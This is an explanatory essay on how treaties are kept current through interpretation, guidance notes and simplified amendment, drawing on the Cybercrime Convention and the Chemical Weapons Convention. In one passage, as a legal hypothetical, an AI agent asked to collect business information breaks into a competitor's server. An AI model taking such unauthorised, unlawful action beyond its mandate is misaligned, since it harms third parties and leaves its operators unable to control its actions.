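# How treaty bodies keep technology treaties up to date, and what that means for AI agreements

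## How the meaning of a treaty can change without a new treaty

In a technology treaty, states agree to ban, limit or regulate the use of a technology, such as a class of weapon, a dangerous material or a way of misusing computers. The treaty stays in force for decades while the technology changes, so somebody eventually has to decide how the original text applies to something the negotiators had never seen.

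The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, is a small example of how new technology can make a treaty's wording uncertain. Its parties must make it a crime to break into a "computer system", which Article 1 defines as a device, or a group of connected devices, that "pursuant to a program, performs automatic processing of data". A smartphone seems to fit this definition, since it runs programs that process data. But the drafters were used to mainframes and desktop machines, and police who want evidence from a phone abroad need to know that the other country reads the definition as they do. The parties' Cybercrime Convention Committee agreed in 2006 that the definition covers smartphones, and recorded the agreement in its first guidance note, adopted in 2012 (*T-CY Guidance Notes*, 2019).

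The wording of the convention stayed the same, and no parliament voted on the change. It is less clear what legal force such a statement has, and at what point a committee is no longer explaining a treaty but writing a new one. Both questions depend on the general law of treaties, which is the same for cybercrime, chemical weapons and any future agreement on AI.

### What goes out of date

Definitions, lists and numerical thresholds become outdated in different ways. A definition becomes outdated when a new device or substance appears that may or may not fit it. A schedule or control list, meaning a list of named items or technical limits to which specific duties attach, becomes outdated when something new is missing from it, for example a compound that chemists have just made. A number can become outdated even when its meaning is still clear. Suppose a rule applies to AI models trained with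 more than a stated amount of computation (a compute threshold). If developers then learn to build equally capable models with less, the threshold no longer covers the right models.

Parties can often fix a definition by agreeing on how to interpret it. Lists and thresholds usually need a change of text, because interpretation can't add a missing chemical to a list or change a number. Drafters who rely on them have to plan for such changes from the start.

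### Ways to update a treaty

The available methods run from advice that nobody has to follow to a further treaty that each state must join.

Expert advice carries the least weight. Scientists or lawyers explain a new development to the parties and say how they think the treaty applies to it, but the parties may ignore them. Interpretive guidance carries more weight because it comes from a treaty body. The body explains how the treaty's existing words apply to a new case, without changing them. The smartphone note is an example.

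Some treaties go further and make certain interpretations binding. Article 1131(2) of the North American Free Trade Agreement, for example, made interpretations by the three governments' commission binding on the tribunals that heard investors' claims. Each government had accepted this procedure when it joined, so later interpretations needed no new ratification.

The remaining methods change the text or add to it. Simplified amendment is a shorter procedure, written into the treaty, for changing technical annexes without ratification by each state. It often works by tacit acceptance, which means a change binds every party that does not object by a deadline. Treaty-makers mostly use it for lists of substances or species, but the changes can be large. In 1993 the parties to the London convention on dumping waste at sea used tacit acceptance to set an end date for dumping industrial waste,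 ban burning it at sea, and ban dumping radioactive waste.

An ordinary amendment changes the main text of a treaty and normally binds only the states that accept it. Under the Basel Convention on trade in hazardous waste, for example, an amendment enters into force once three-quarters of the relevant parties have accepted it, and only among those that have. A protocol is a further treaty attached to an existing one, and states must join it separately. The Budapest Convention has two protocols, and a state can belong to the convention without joining either.

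### The Vienna Convention rules

Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out the rules for interpreting treaties. International courts treat both articles as customary law, so the rules also apply to states that never joined the convention and to treaties older than it.

Article 31 requires an interpreter to read a treaty's words in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Under paragraph 3, the interpreter must also take into account any subsequent agreement between the parties about what the treaty means or how it applies, any subsequent practice in applying the treaty that establishes such an agreement, and any relevant rules of international law between them. Subsequent agreement and subsequent practice differ mainly in proof, because the parties state their common position in an agreement,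 whereas an interpreter has to infer it from their practice.

Article 32 covers supplementary material, including the negotiating record and practice by only some of the parties. An interpreter may use this material to confirm a reading reached under Article 31, or to settle the meaning where Article 31 leaves it obscure or leads to an absurd result. Practice by only some of the parties carries less weight than practice under Article 31 because it does not show that all the parties agree.

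Article 39's general rule is that a treaty "may be amended by agreement between the parties", and it prescribes no form for that agreement. Under Article 40, unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment to a treaty among many states does not bind a party that declines to join the amendment.

A later agreement can interpret a treaty or amend it. Neither kind needs a particular form, but their legal effects differ greatly. An interpretation is meant to state what the parties have already promised, so it bears on the treaty as it applies to all of them, whereas an amendment is a new promise. A government therefore has a reason to call a change an interpretation if it wants the change to apply quickly to all parties, and an amendment if it dislikes the change.

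Even a true subsequent agreement is not necessarily binding. The International Law Commission (2022), a United Nations body of lawyers that codifies international law, stressed in the report of its 2018 session that Article 31 requires interpreters to take such an agreement "into account" alongside the treaty's text and purpose, but they need not treat it as conclusive. National courts have disagreed on this. Germany's Federal Fiscal Court has assumed that these agreements can have certain binding effects, while appeal judges in New Zealand and Hong Kong kept to the "into account" wording. The parties can make an interpretation binding, as in the North American clause. A state that has agreed to a shared interpretation also cannot simply drop it when it becomes inconvenient, because good faith protects the expectations the others have formed.

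### Where interpretation stops

The International Law Commission's report contains thirteen conclusions on how later agreements and practice affect a treaty. The work began in 2009 in a study group named "Treaties over time", under the German lawyer Georg Nolte, according to the Commission's online guide to the project, *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to interpretation of treaties*. The United Nations General Assembly took note of the conclusions in December 2018. They are the most careful statement of the law that governments have had a chance to comment on, though they are not a treaty.

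Under Conclusion 7, when the parties agree on something while applying a treaty, an interpreter presumes that they meant to interpret it, not to amend or modify it. The conclusion also states that the possibility of amending a treaty through practice alone "has not been generally recognized".

The International Law Commission's draft of the Vienna Convention included an Article 38, which allowed the parties to modify a treaty through practice that showed their agreement to do so. At the Vienna Conference in 1968, several states objected on constitutional grounds, because a treaty that parliament had approved could be changed without parliament hearing of it. The conference voted to delete the article by 53 to 15, with 26 abstentions.

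Lawyers still disagree about what the vote settled. Many writers hold that the states merely declined to regulate the matter, and that modification by practice therefore survives as customary law. International courts have mostly avoided saying so. The European Court of Human Rights went furthest, in *Al-Saadoon and Mufdhi v. the United Kingdom* (2010). The European human rights convention made an exception for the death penalty. By then all but two member states had signed a protocol abolishing the penalty altogether, nearly all the signatories had ratified it, and no member state was carrying out executions. The Court found these facts "strongly indicative" that the parties had amended the convention to remove the exception. By contrast, the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization refused any interpretation that would create a new obligation or prolong one that was due to expire,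 but the organisation's rules forbid its judges to add to members' obligations. The International Law Commission concluded from this contrast that the answer depends first on the treaty itself. Where a treaty gives no indication, the Commission found no clear rule.

In practice, the line between interpreting a treaty and amending it is less strict than the 1968 vote suggests, because courts that will not say a treaty has been amended will accept a very broad interpretation of it. For example, the ordinary meaning of Article 5 of the 1944 civil aviation convention does not seem to require charter flights to get permission to land on the way. But states have demanded permission for so long that lawyers now generally accept that the article requires it. An agreed reading can therefore reverse the apparent effect of a treaty's words and still be treated as interpretation. One author cited by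 the Commission called the line "difficult, if not impossible, to fix".

The parties to the London convention on sea dumping agreed on a wider meaning of the treaty before they formally amended it. In 1990 they resolved that the convention was the proper forum to address the disposal of low-level radioactive waste under the seabed from the sea. Two scholars have described this resolution as in effect widening the definition of "dumping". In 1993 the parties amended an annex, building on the resolution, and the Commission treats that amendment as confirmation that the resolution was an agreed interpretation of the treaty.

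A decision under the Basel Convention is more striking because it determined how hard the treaty would be to amend. The amendment clause required acceptance by three-quarters of the parties, but it did not make clear whether that meant the parties at the time of the vote or the larger number at the time acceptances were counted. In 2011 the conference agreed on the smaller number, after debating whether that choice required a formal amendment. The United Nations Legal Counsel had favoured the other reading. Japan joined the decision but had the record show that it accepted the approach in this instance only.

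There are still good reasons to distinguish between interpreting a treaty and amending it. If informal practice could easily rewrite a treaty, its amendment procedure would serve little purpose, and a cautious state would have reason not to join.

### Words whose meaning can evolve

A treaty can also stay up to date because the parties chose terms whose meaning they intended to change over time, a case covered by Conclusion 8. Lawyers distinguish a contemporaneous reading, which gives a term the meaning it had when states concluded the treaty, from an evolutive reading, which gives it the meaning it has when the treaty is applied. The Commission declined to favor either. An interpreter has to determine whether the parties can be presumed to have intended a term to evolve, and later agreements and practice help with this.

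The leading example is the Navigational Rights case, which the International Court of Justice decided in 2009. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica the right to navigate part of the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua, for purposes of *comercio*, or commerce. By the time of the case, Costa Rica was taking tourists along the river, and Nicaragua argued for an older, narrower meaning of the word. The Court reasoned that *comercio* is a generic term, so the parties must have known that its meaning was likely to change over time, and that they had made the treaty for a very long period. It therefore presumed that they intended the word's meaning to evolve, and applied the present meaning, which includes tourism.

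Judge Skotnikov reached the same result for a different reason. He rejected the presumption about what the parties intended in 1858 and relied on their later conduct. Costa Rican operators had carried tourists for at least a decade without protest from Nicaragua, which suggested that the two states now agreed on the meaning. In a technology treaty, the majority's reasoning would let a court apply an old term to a new device as soon as a case arises, but it relies on a guess about what the negotiators would have wanted. Skotnikov's approach uses better evidence, though that evidence takes years to accumulate.

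Courts have tended to keep the meaning of specific terms in boundary treaties fixed, such as "watershed", the main channel of a river, or place names, and to let the meaning of general terms such as "natural resources" change. The parties' later practice can also settle what a term means. When passengers claimed for purely mental harm under a 1929 air-transport convention, the United States Supreme Court looked at the parties' later conduct and found that most had always taken "bodily injury" to mean physical injury.

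This distinction does not always hold. In the Iron Rhine arbitration between Belgium and the Netherlands, the tribunal gave an evolutive reading even to fairly technical rules about a railway, because the line had to remain usable as its operation and capacity changed. Judges have also acknowledged the practical pressure to update treaties through interpretation. In a New Zealand case on the 1980 child abduction convention, Judge Chambers wrote that revising the text was "simply impracticable" with so many states involved, so any updating had to come through interpretation.

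The definition of a computer system fits the Court's reasoning well because it is general, it describes a function, and the convention has no end date. The drafters also chose technology-neutral wording, which describes conduct or purpose rather than particular devices, so that the convention's offences would cover future technologies. A list of named chemicals looks much more like a list of place names, and a compute threshold is even more specific.

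### When all the parties meet

Most updating happens in meetings. Conclusion 11 covers the decisions of a conference of the parties, which is the meeting of all states bound by a treaty. The effect of these decisions depends first on the treaty and the rules of procedure. A decision also counts as a subsequent agreement to the extent that it expresses "agreement in substance" about what the treaty means, whatever its form or title. The review conferences of the Biological Weapons Convention, held every few years to examine how that treaty is working, have produced many such agreements.

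Many conference decisions fall short of this because the states did not mean to interpret the treaty. For example, the parties to the tobacco control convention once listed taxes and fees that governments might use to pay for testing tobacco products. The list only offers practical options, though the parties did imply that all of them were compatible with the convention.

Adopting a decision by consensus does not prove that the parties agree on how to read the treaty. Consensus means that no participating state formally objects, and a state may keep quiet for many reasons. In 2002, when the conference of the Convention on Biological Diversity was considering principles on invasive species, Australia said that it could not accept them and that its formal objection stood. The president declared the text adopted anyway, and a footnote to the decision records the objection. The United Nations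 Legal Counsel later advised that a state may join a consensus and still dissociate itself from the substance of the text. In its judgment on Japanese whaling, the International Court of Justice also distinguished the form of a collective decision from agreement in substance. Even when the parties do agree, their decision is only something to take into account when interpreting the treaty, unless the treaty gives it more force.

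The International Law Commission's conclusion 11 excludes conferences in which states act as members of an organ of an international organisation. The Commission gives the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, as an example. Conclusion 12 covers these bodies instead. Articles 31 and 32 still govern the interpretation of the founding treaty, but the organisation's practice can contribute to the treaty's meaning, and the organisation's own rules take precedence. An agreement that creates an organisation therefore gives its members more material for updating the agreement than one that creates only a meeting.

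### What experts can do

Conclusion 13 is about expert bodies, which the Commission defined narrowly. A treaty must set up the body, its members must serve in their personal capacity, without government instructions, and it cannot be an organ of an international organisation. The committees that monitor human rights treaties are the standard example.

Such experts cannot make a subsequent agreement, because they are not parties to the treaty. In 2008 the Human Rights Committee drafted a comment suggesting that its own body of decisions, or states' acquiescence in them, amounted to practice establishing the parties' agreement. The United States and others objected, and the committee dropped the passage. An interpreter also may not presume that a state has accepted an expert opinion because it said nothing, since governments cannot be expected to answer every one.

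Experts can still start a change in a treaty's meaning that states later complete. In 2002 the United Nations committee on economic and social rights declared that its treaty implied a human right to water. After years of debate, the General Assembly adopted the committee's definition without a vote in 2015, although the United States dissociated itself from the paragraph containing it. Thirteen years is a long time in computing. Courts can act sooner than states. In the 2010 *Diallo* case, the International Court of Justice said it should give "great weight" to the Human Rights Committee's reading of its treaty but did not have to follow it.

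The Budapest Convention's Cybercrime Convention Committee (T-CY) falls outside this definition because its members represent states. The Commission regards the output of such a body as practice of the states that act through it. The committee's *Guidance Notes* (2025) describes the notes as reflecting the common understanding of the parties, which is what a subsequent agreement requires. This is good evidence of what the committee intends, but a court would still have to ask whether every party shares the committee's reading.

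### Five views and three questions

These rules leave treaty-makers much choice, and existing treaties differ in their approach. Supporters of broad wording would describe the conduct in general terms and let a committee of the parties explain it as cases arise, as under the cybercrime convention. Others prefer precise lists that can be amended quickly, with a science board to advise the conference, and their best example is the chemical weapons treaty. Others trust periodic review, in which all the parties meet every few years to consider what science has changed, as under the biological weapons treaty. In export controls, a small group of states with the relevant industries lets its technical experts work out revisions to shared lists, mostly outside any treaty. Opponents of all these approaches hold that a real change in what states have promised needs their formal consent, by amendment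 or protocol, however long that takes.

These views differ first on how quickly a rule changes after the technology does. They also differ on whether one state can stop an update and, if not, how many it takes. The hardest disagreement is over whether an update may bind a state that never agreed to it, or that agreed years earlier only to the procedure that produced it.

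## Broad wording explained by a committee, as in the cybercrime convention

Supporters of broad wording want a treaty that rarely needs updating. If a treaty describes the prohibited conduct without specifying the technology used, the rule usually still applies when the technology changes. Some cases will still be unclear, so the parties can send people who investigate and prosecute such crimes to agree on what the wording covers. The parties to the Budapest Convention have worked this way since 2006, when their Cybercrime Convention Committee (T-CY) first met.

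### Describing conduct instead of devices

Article 2 of the convention obliges each party to make it a crime to access a computer system intentionally and "without right". It names no method of breaking in, so it covers both someone who guesses a password and someone who uses software that did not exist in 2001. Article 5 covers anyone who seriously hinders a computer system by transmitting, deleting or altering data, whatever program they use. Most of the convention's nine articles that define offences are similarly broad. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) reprints the treaty with its protocols and guidance.

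It also matters who interprets the convention's wording. At their plenary in June 2026, the parties called the committee's "practitioner-driven nature" a key factor in keeping the convention relevant and responsive, according to the Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026). Prosecutors and police tend to encounter new kinds of crime before diplomats do. They also know which reading of an article would help them get evidence from abroad, and they have to work with that reading afterwards.

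The convention's approach has spread well beyond its members. According to a Council of Europe report, 134 states had updated their criminal law in line with the convention by December 2025, up from 70 in 2013. The convention had only 81 parties in January 2026. This spread is good evidence that very different legal systems can use the same broad wording. It is weaker evidence that the committee's guidance keeps the wording current, because the Council of Europe credits the spread partly to the work of its own office, which helps governments fight cybercrime.

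### Who sits on the committee and how it decides

Article 46 requires the parties to consult "as appropriate" on how well the convention is working, on new legal and technological developments, and on whether to supplement or amend the text. It does not set up a committee of the parties or give anyone the power to issue binding interpretations. The parties began to call their consultations the T-CY, and in 2013 they adopted working rules for it. The current rules are in the Council of Europe's *T-CY Rules of Procedure* (2026).

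Each party appoints a head of delegation, who must have the necessary experience and be able to represent the government's position. Each party has one vote. States that have signed the convention or been invited to join may attend as non-voting observers, as may organisations such as Interpol and the African Union Commission. The committee holds two plenaries a year if its budget allows, meets behind closed doors, and publishes whatever it adopts. A Bureau directs the work between plenaries. It consists of the chair, the vice-chair and at least four other delegates, whom the parties elect for two years, and the previous chair may stay on for a time.

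The committee normally decides by consensus. If it cannot, most decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. The committee can adopt an opinion on the meaning of the convention this way, but only a unanimous opinion can become a Guidance Note, which is presented as the parties' common understanding. One state can therefore block a note, though it may not be able to stop the others from adopting the same reading as an ordinary opinion. The parties can change most of the rules by a two-thirds majority, but they must be unanimous to remove a unanimity requirement.

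### From draft to adoption

The Bureau prepares draft notes with help from Council of Europe staff, and the plenary discusses them. Delegations get the draft agenda at least two weeks before the meeting. The plenary may adopt a draft or send it back. In December 2013, for example, it asked the Bureau to update a draft note, according to the Council of Europe report of that meeting. The rules also let the parties adopt documents in writing or at an online meeting.

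The time the committee takes to adopt a note has varied. It decided to issue notes in December 2012 and adopted five at a single plenary six months later, according to the Council of Europe's *T-CY Plenaries*. A note on election interference took about seven months, from a proposal at the November 2018 plenary to adoption in July 2019. A note on Article 32, which concerns police access to data in other countries, was in the committee's files in 2013 but was not approved until December 2014. A draft on orders that make service providers hand over subscriber information dates from 2015, and the committee was still discussing a revised version in November 2016. The parties seem to agree more quickly that a new technique falls under a crime they all already condemn than on what each other's police may do.

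The Cybercrime Convention Committee had adopted 14 notes by November 2025, according to its list for that month's plenary. One explains the term "computer system". Nine deal with types of crime: botnets, attacks that overload a website with traffic, identity theft and phishing, attacks on critical infrastructure, malware, spam, terrorism, election interference and ransomware. The other four deal with investigation and cooperation: access to data across borders, production orders for subscriber information, the scope of the convention's investigative powers, and information that one state sends another without being asked.

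### Phones and botnets

The note on computer systems shows how the Cybercrime Convention Committee reasons from a general definition. The committee observed that a modern phone can produce, process and transmit data, for example when it sends an e-mail or downloads a document. While doing so, the phone processes "computer data" and creates "traffic data", two terms that the convention defines separately. The committee concluded that the phone is then acting as a computer system, and reached the same result for tablets, personal digital assistants and "similar" devices. It also checked this reading against the Explanatory Report, the official commentary that the Council of Europe adopted alongside the treaty.

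The conclusion has wide effects because so many articles use the term. Breaking into a phone counts as illegal access under Article 2, and jamming it can count as system interference under Article 5. According to a Council of Europe plenary report, the parties later agreed that the definition has the same scope as "information system" in a 2013 European Union directive on cyberattacks, so that states under both sets of rules need not maintain separate categories. This was an easy question, and the note was useful mainly because it spared the parties from arguing it case by case.

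Botnets were harder, because the convention does not contain the word. A botnet is a network of computers that a criminal has infected with malicious software and controls remotely, often without the owners' knowledge. In its note of June 2013, the committee separated the acts involved in building and using a botnet and matched each one to an article, rather than trying to fit botnets under a single offence.

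| Article | What it covers | How the committee applied it to botnets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Illegal access | Building a botnet requires illegal access to other people's computers, and the botnet may then break into more |
| 3 | Illegal interception | Some botnets intercept private transmissions |
| 4 | Interference with data | Creating a botnet always alters data on the infected machines |
| 5 | Interference with systems | Some botnets stop a system from working, for example by flooding it with traffic |
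| 6 | Tools for committing crimes under Articles 2 to 5 | The botnet is such a tool, and so is the software for making or running it |
| 7 and 8 | Computer-related forgery and fraud | A botnet may pass off false data as genuine, or take one person's property for another's gain |
| 9 and 10 | Child abuse images and copyright infringement | A botnet may distribute illegal material |
| 11 | Attempting or assisting a crime | Criminals may use a botnet to attempt or assist several of these offences |
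| 13 | Penalties | States should punish botnet crimes effectively and in proportion to the harm |

The reasoning on Articles 2 and 4 is strong, since a criminal cannot build a botnet without getting into other people's machines and changing what is on them. Most of the other entries depend on what a particular botnet does. The boldest claim is that every botnet is a "device" under Article 6. That article covers devices designed or adapted "primarily" to commit the listed offences, but a botnet consists largely of ordinary home and office computers. The committee therefore has to treat the infected network as a single adapted device, which is a reasonable reading but not the only one.

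A footnote to the same entry seems to go beyond the treaty. When joining, a state may enter a reservation, declaring that it will not apply all of Article 6, but it must still prohibit the sale and distribution of passwords and access codes. According to the footnote, such a state must criminalise the sale and distribution of the "devices" that the article covers. Taken literally, this would also stop states from opting out of the ban on selling and distributing hacking software. The committee may have used "devices" loosely, as in the article's title. Even so, an imprecise sentence in a guidance document could enlarge a state's duties without anyone proposing an amendment.

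### What a "common understanding" is worth in law

The convention requires governments to prohibit certain conduct in their own laws, so prosecutors charge suspects under national law and judges interpret national statutes. A Guidance Note therefore does not make anything a crime, and it helps most where the national statute is as broad as the treaty. In the botnet note, the committee acknowledged that some parties' penalties might be too lenient and that those states might need to change their legislation.

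Between governments, the strongest argument for giving a note legal weight is that it is a subsequent agreement. The unanimity rule supports this argument because delegations that adopt a note know that it states a shared reading of the treaty. Their support is therefore better evidence of agreement than an ordinary consensus would be. The Explanatory Report carries less weight because its preface states that it is not an authoritative interpretation, although the committee relies on it for the principle of technology-neutral wording.

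The claim is weakest for states that were absent when the committee adopted a note. A quorum is a majority of delegations, currently 42 of the 82 parties, and the rules do not define whether "unanimously" means every party or every delegation that votes. In practice, attendance is much higher than the quorum. Council of Europe figures show that 75 parties attended the plenary in November 2025 and 67 attended in June 2026. If delegations adopted a note with 67 parties present, a court might have to decide whether the other 15 had accepted it by saying nothing. Many parties also joined after the committee had adopted its early notes. They could read the notes before joining, but ratifying the convention did not require them to endorse any.

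If two parties disagree about the meaning of an article, Article 45 requires them to negotiate or use another peaceful method they both accept. They may take the dispute to the European Committee on Crime Problems, which oversees the Council of Europe's work on criminal law, to an arbitral tribunal, or to the International Court of Justice. The article does not oblige any of these bodies to follow a Guidance Note.

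The committee can press states to keep their laws in line with the convention. It selects articles of the convention, sends every party a questionnaire, and adopts a report that may address recommendations to a named state. That state's delegation does not vote on its own case. The committee then reviews progress within 18 months. According to the Council of Europe's draft plan for 2026 and 2027, the committee had by then completed three rounds of these assessments. The pressure is mild, however. In June 2026 the committee was still urging some parties to answer questions about an assessment of Article 19.

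### AI-generated images of child abuse

The committee's most direct statement about AI so far concerns child abuse images. On 2 June 2026 it held its first joint session with the Lanzarote Committee, which monitors a 2007 Council of Europe treaty on protecting children from sexual exploitation and abuse. The two committees adopted the Council of Europe's *Joint statement on AI-generated or altered child sexual exploitation or sexual abuse* (2026). They found that the offences in both treaties already cover such material, whether someone used AI to alter a picture of a real child or to make a picture of a child who does not exist. Police could therefore use the treaties' existing powers and channels of cooperation to investigate.

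Article 9 of the Budapest Convention shows the value of broad wording better than the smartphone note does. It prohibits several acts involving "child pornography", the term the drafters used in 2001, and its definition includes "realistic images representing a minor". The image doesn't have to show a real child, so the 2001 wording plainly covers such images when they are made by image generators.

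The statement is not a Guidance Note, and the two committees did not describe it as the parties' common understanding. Their memberships also differ in size, since the Budapest Convention had 82 parties in June 2026 and the Lanzarote Convention had 48, according to the Council of Europe factsheet *AI-generated child sexual exploitation and sexual abuse material* (2026). Still, the statement's reading of Article 9 is so close to the text that its legal status may not matter much for states that accept the whole article.

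Article 9(4) lets a party reserve the right not to apply the clause on realistic images, and a party that does so has no duty under that clause to criminalise fully synthetic pictures. The committees encouraged parties to review their reservations and assess whether these "remain appropriate", because AI had made such material more realistic and far more plentiful since states adopted the treaties. The factsheet explains that the provisions apply to fully synthetic material but does not mention that a state can opt out.

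The reservation also creates a difficulty with altered pictures. The definition's first clause, which no state may opt out of, covers a real minor "engaged in sexually explicit conduct". If someone uses AI to put a real child's face into such a scene, one could argue that the picture depicts that child, or that it is only a realistic image. The joint statement treats both kinds of material as covered without specifying which clause applies. For a state with a reservation, that could decide whether the convention requires it to prohibit the picture.

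### The study on AI and cybercrime

The committee has moved more slowly on other uses of AI. In June 2024 the plenary asked its Bureau for options, and in December it set up a working group to start in January 2025. The group consists of the Bureau and up to 15 other members or experts from the parties. The Council of Europe's *Working group on artificial intelligence Terms of Reference* (2026) requires the group to prepare a mapping study, a survey of how existing law applies to a subject. The study must cover crimes against AI systems, crimes committed with them, police use of AI to investigate and gather evidence, and the safeguards that apply.

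A Council of Europe conference in June 2025 had already concluded that the convention's offences and cooperation tools were "likely to be applicable" to a range of AI cases, and it expected the study to provide more detail. A year later, the plenary extended the group's mandate to the end of October 2026, asked parties for comments and examples by 10 July, and requested the final study for its meeting on 12 and 13 October.

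That meeting took place in Strasbourg as planned. The Council of Europe's *Octopus Conference 2026* (2026), the web page for a cybercrime conference that opened the following day, gives the plenary's dates but not what the committee decided about the study. The committee's rules require it to publish any document it adopts.

Adopting the study would still leave open what the convention means for AI. The working group may recommend new Guidance Notes, but the Bureau would then have to draft them and the parties would have to approve them unanimously. The committee's study of virtual assets, such as cryptocurrencies, went through a similar process. The plenary was presented with a questionnaire on the subject in December 2024. In June 2026 it adopted the finished study and asked the Bureau to suggest next steps.

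### What guidance cannot change

Critics of this approach can point out that no note or joint statement can remove a reservation, because only the state that made it can withdraw it. Supporters can fairly reply that Article 43 already requires a state to withdraw a reservation "as soon as circumstances so permit", and that the Council of Europe's Secretary General may ask about the prospects. When the committees argued that AI had changed the scale of the problem, they gave governments a reason to revisit that duty. The option of a reservation may also have helped some states to join. But Article 43 sets no deadline, and each government judges for itself when circumstances permit.

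The committee also cannot create an offence. The titles of its notes on election interference and ransomware reflect this by referring only to "aspects" of those subjects. Breaking into an electoral register is illegal access under Article 2, but posting false stories from one's own accounts does not appear to be an offence under the convention, and the committee could not make it one by interpreting the existing offences more broadly. This limit has a strong justification in criminal law, because people should be able to know in advance what they may be punished for.

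The committee could reach this limit quite often with AI. Articles 2 to 9 apply only to acts that someone commits intentionally. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to collect business information, and the agent breaks into a competitor's server to get it. If nobody at the company wanted or expected a break-in, it is hard to say whose intentional act it was. The committee might agree on how to treat an operator who knew the agent was likely to do this, but punishing an operator who was merely careless would probably require a new offence.

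Article 6 raises a similar problem for the makers of AI tools. It would cover a program built mainly to write malware. A general-purpose model that can write malware is not "designed or adapted primarily" for crime, so its developer seems to fall outside the article. In the joint statement, the committees suggested that states hold service providers accountable if their tools enable people to generate child abuse images and lack reasonable safeguards. They listed this among measures that parties "may consider", not as something the treaties already require.

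Supporters can answer that guidance notes don't have to cover every new case. The T-CY may also prepare new treaties for the Council of Europe's governments to adopt, and the parties used a Second Additional Protocol for new forms of cooperation on electronic evidence. On this view, broad wording covers most new cases and formal lawmaking fills the few real gaps. This is a convincing defence of using notes and protocols together, but it would not justify an agreement that had only a committee to interpret it and no workable way to add to the text.

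### Paying for the committee

The arrangement also depends on money that the treaty does not guarantee. The Council of Europe's ordinary budget is too small to support the committee's work, including its plenaries, so the committee relies on voluntary contributions to the Octopus Project, which supports its work. In June 2026 the plenary noted that the project's current financing would run out by January 2027, and that without new money it would have to consider in October other ways of working. The committee was already appealing for contributions in December 2013.

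A shortage of money would not undo the notes that the committee has adopted, and the parties would still have to consult each other under Article 46. More of them could take part online, as 61 of the 241 people at the June plenary did, or they could decide in writing. The plenary also scheduled another meeting for June 2027. But a poorer committee would probably produce new guidance more slowly, because somebody has to carry out studies and prepare drafts before the parties can agree. Article 46 leaves the parties to cover any costs that the Council of Europe does not, in whatever way they decide. Under the committee's rules, a decision that obliges them to pay must be unanimous, so a single state can block it.

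## Lists with a fast amendment procedure, as in the chemical weapons treaty

The cybercrime committee can explain what its treaty means but has no quick way to add to the text. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997 and had 193 parties by 2021, do have a quick way to update theirs. Its negotiators wrote a ban broad enough to cover chemicals that nobody had made yet, and attached lists of chemicals that the parties can change without ratification.

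Supporters of this design argue that a ban defined by purpose and a list of chemicals make up for each other's weaknesses. The ban does not go out of date, but inspectors cannot use it to decide which factories to visit. They can use the list for that, but a list alone would let a weapon-maker escape the rules by choosing a chemical that is not on it. When a treaty has both, an outdated list makes inspection less effective but does not make any weapon legal.

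### A ban by purpose, and lists for inspection

Article I of the treaty forbids the parties to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Such a chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, and the exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This rule is called the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

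The criterion is therefore based on a chemical's purpose and quantity. A water company may keep chlorine to disinfect its supply, but an army that puts the same chlorine in a shell has made a chemical weapon. A laboratory that needs a few grams of a poison for research cannot justify keeping a tonne.

The three schedules determine what states must declare and what the OPCW, the body that carries out the convention, routinely inspects. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and close relatives that have few or no peaceful uses. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total and must declare the facilities that make them. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. For both, states must declare and accept inspections only above set amounts, which are much higher for Schedule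 3. Companies can lawfully make scheduled chemicals, and the ban on chemical weapons can also apply to chemicals that are not on any schedule.

### Changing a list, step by step

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* contains both an ordinary amendment procedure and a simplified one. All changes to the schedules go through the simplified procedure. So do changes to other annexes, if they concern only administrative or technical matters, although the negotiators excluded the rules on challenge inspections, which one party can demand of another, and some rules on confidentiality. The procedure works as follows:

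1. A party sends its proposal to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff. The Director-General promptly passes it to all parties and to the Executive Council, on which 41 of them sit.
2. The Director-General has 60 days from receiving the proposal to evaluate its consequences and report on them.
3. The Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend that the parties adopt or reject it. It also considers whether the proposal qualifies for the simplified procedure. The parties must acknowledge the recommendation within 10 days.
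4. Each party then has 90 days from receiving the recommendation to object. If none does, the recommendation stands, whether it was to adopt the change or to reject it.
5. If a single party objects, the matter goes to the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote. The Conference decides at its next session.
6. An approved change enters into force for all parties 180 days after the Director-General notifies them of the approval, unless the Council recommends or the Conference decides on another period.

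If every stage takes its full time, a change that nobody opposes takes about a year. If a state objects, the change must also wait for the Conference, which holds one regular session a year. The Conference first seeks consensus on matters of substance and, failing that, decides by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. One state can therefore delay a change to a list but cannot block it. The Council cannot block a proposal on its own either, because a single objection to its rejection also sends the matter to the Conference.

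The ordinary procedure, which applies to the main text, is much harder to complete. A third of the parties must support holding a special conference, where a majority of all parties must vote for the amendment and none may vote against it. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify it. The negotiators therefore gave the ban much stronger protection than the lists.

### The Novichok listing

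On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the English city of Salisbury. Someone had poisoned them with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed in secret. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after exposure to the same agent.

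The agent was on none of the schedules. Using it as a weapon was illegal under the general purpose criterion, but a state that made small amounts had no duty under the schedules to declare them. A former Soviet chemist had made the Novichok programme public in the early 1990s, before the convention opened for signature, but when the OPCW's scientific advisers prepared for the treaty's 2013 review conference, they reported that they had too little information to comment on whether Novichoks existed. Under Article XV, a state has to propose a listing, and none had. Listing an agent also means publishing what it is, which gives governments that know about a secret one a reason to keep quiet.

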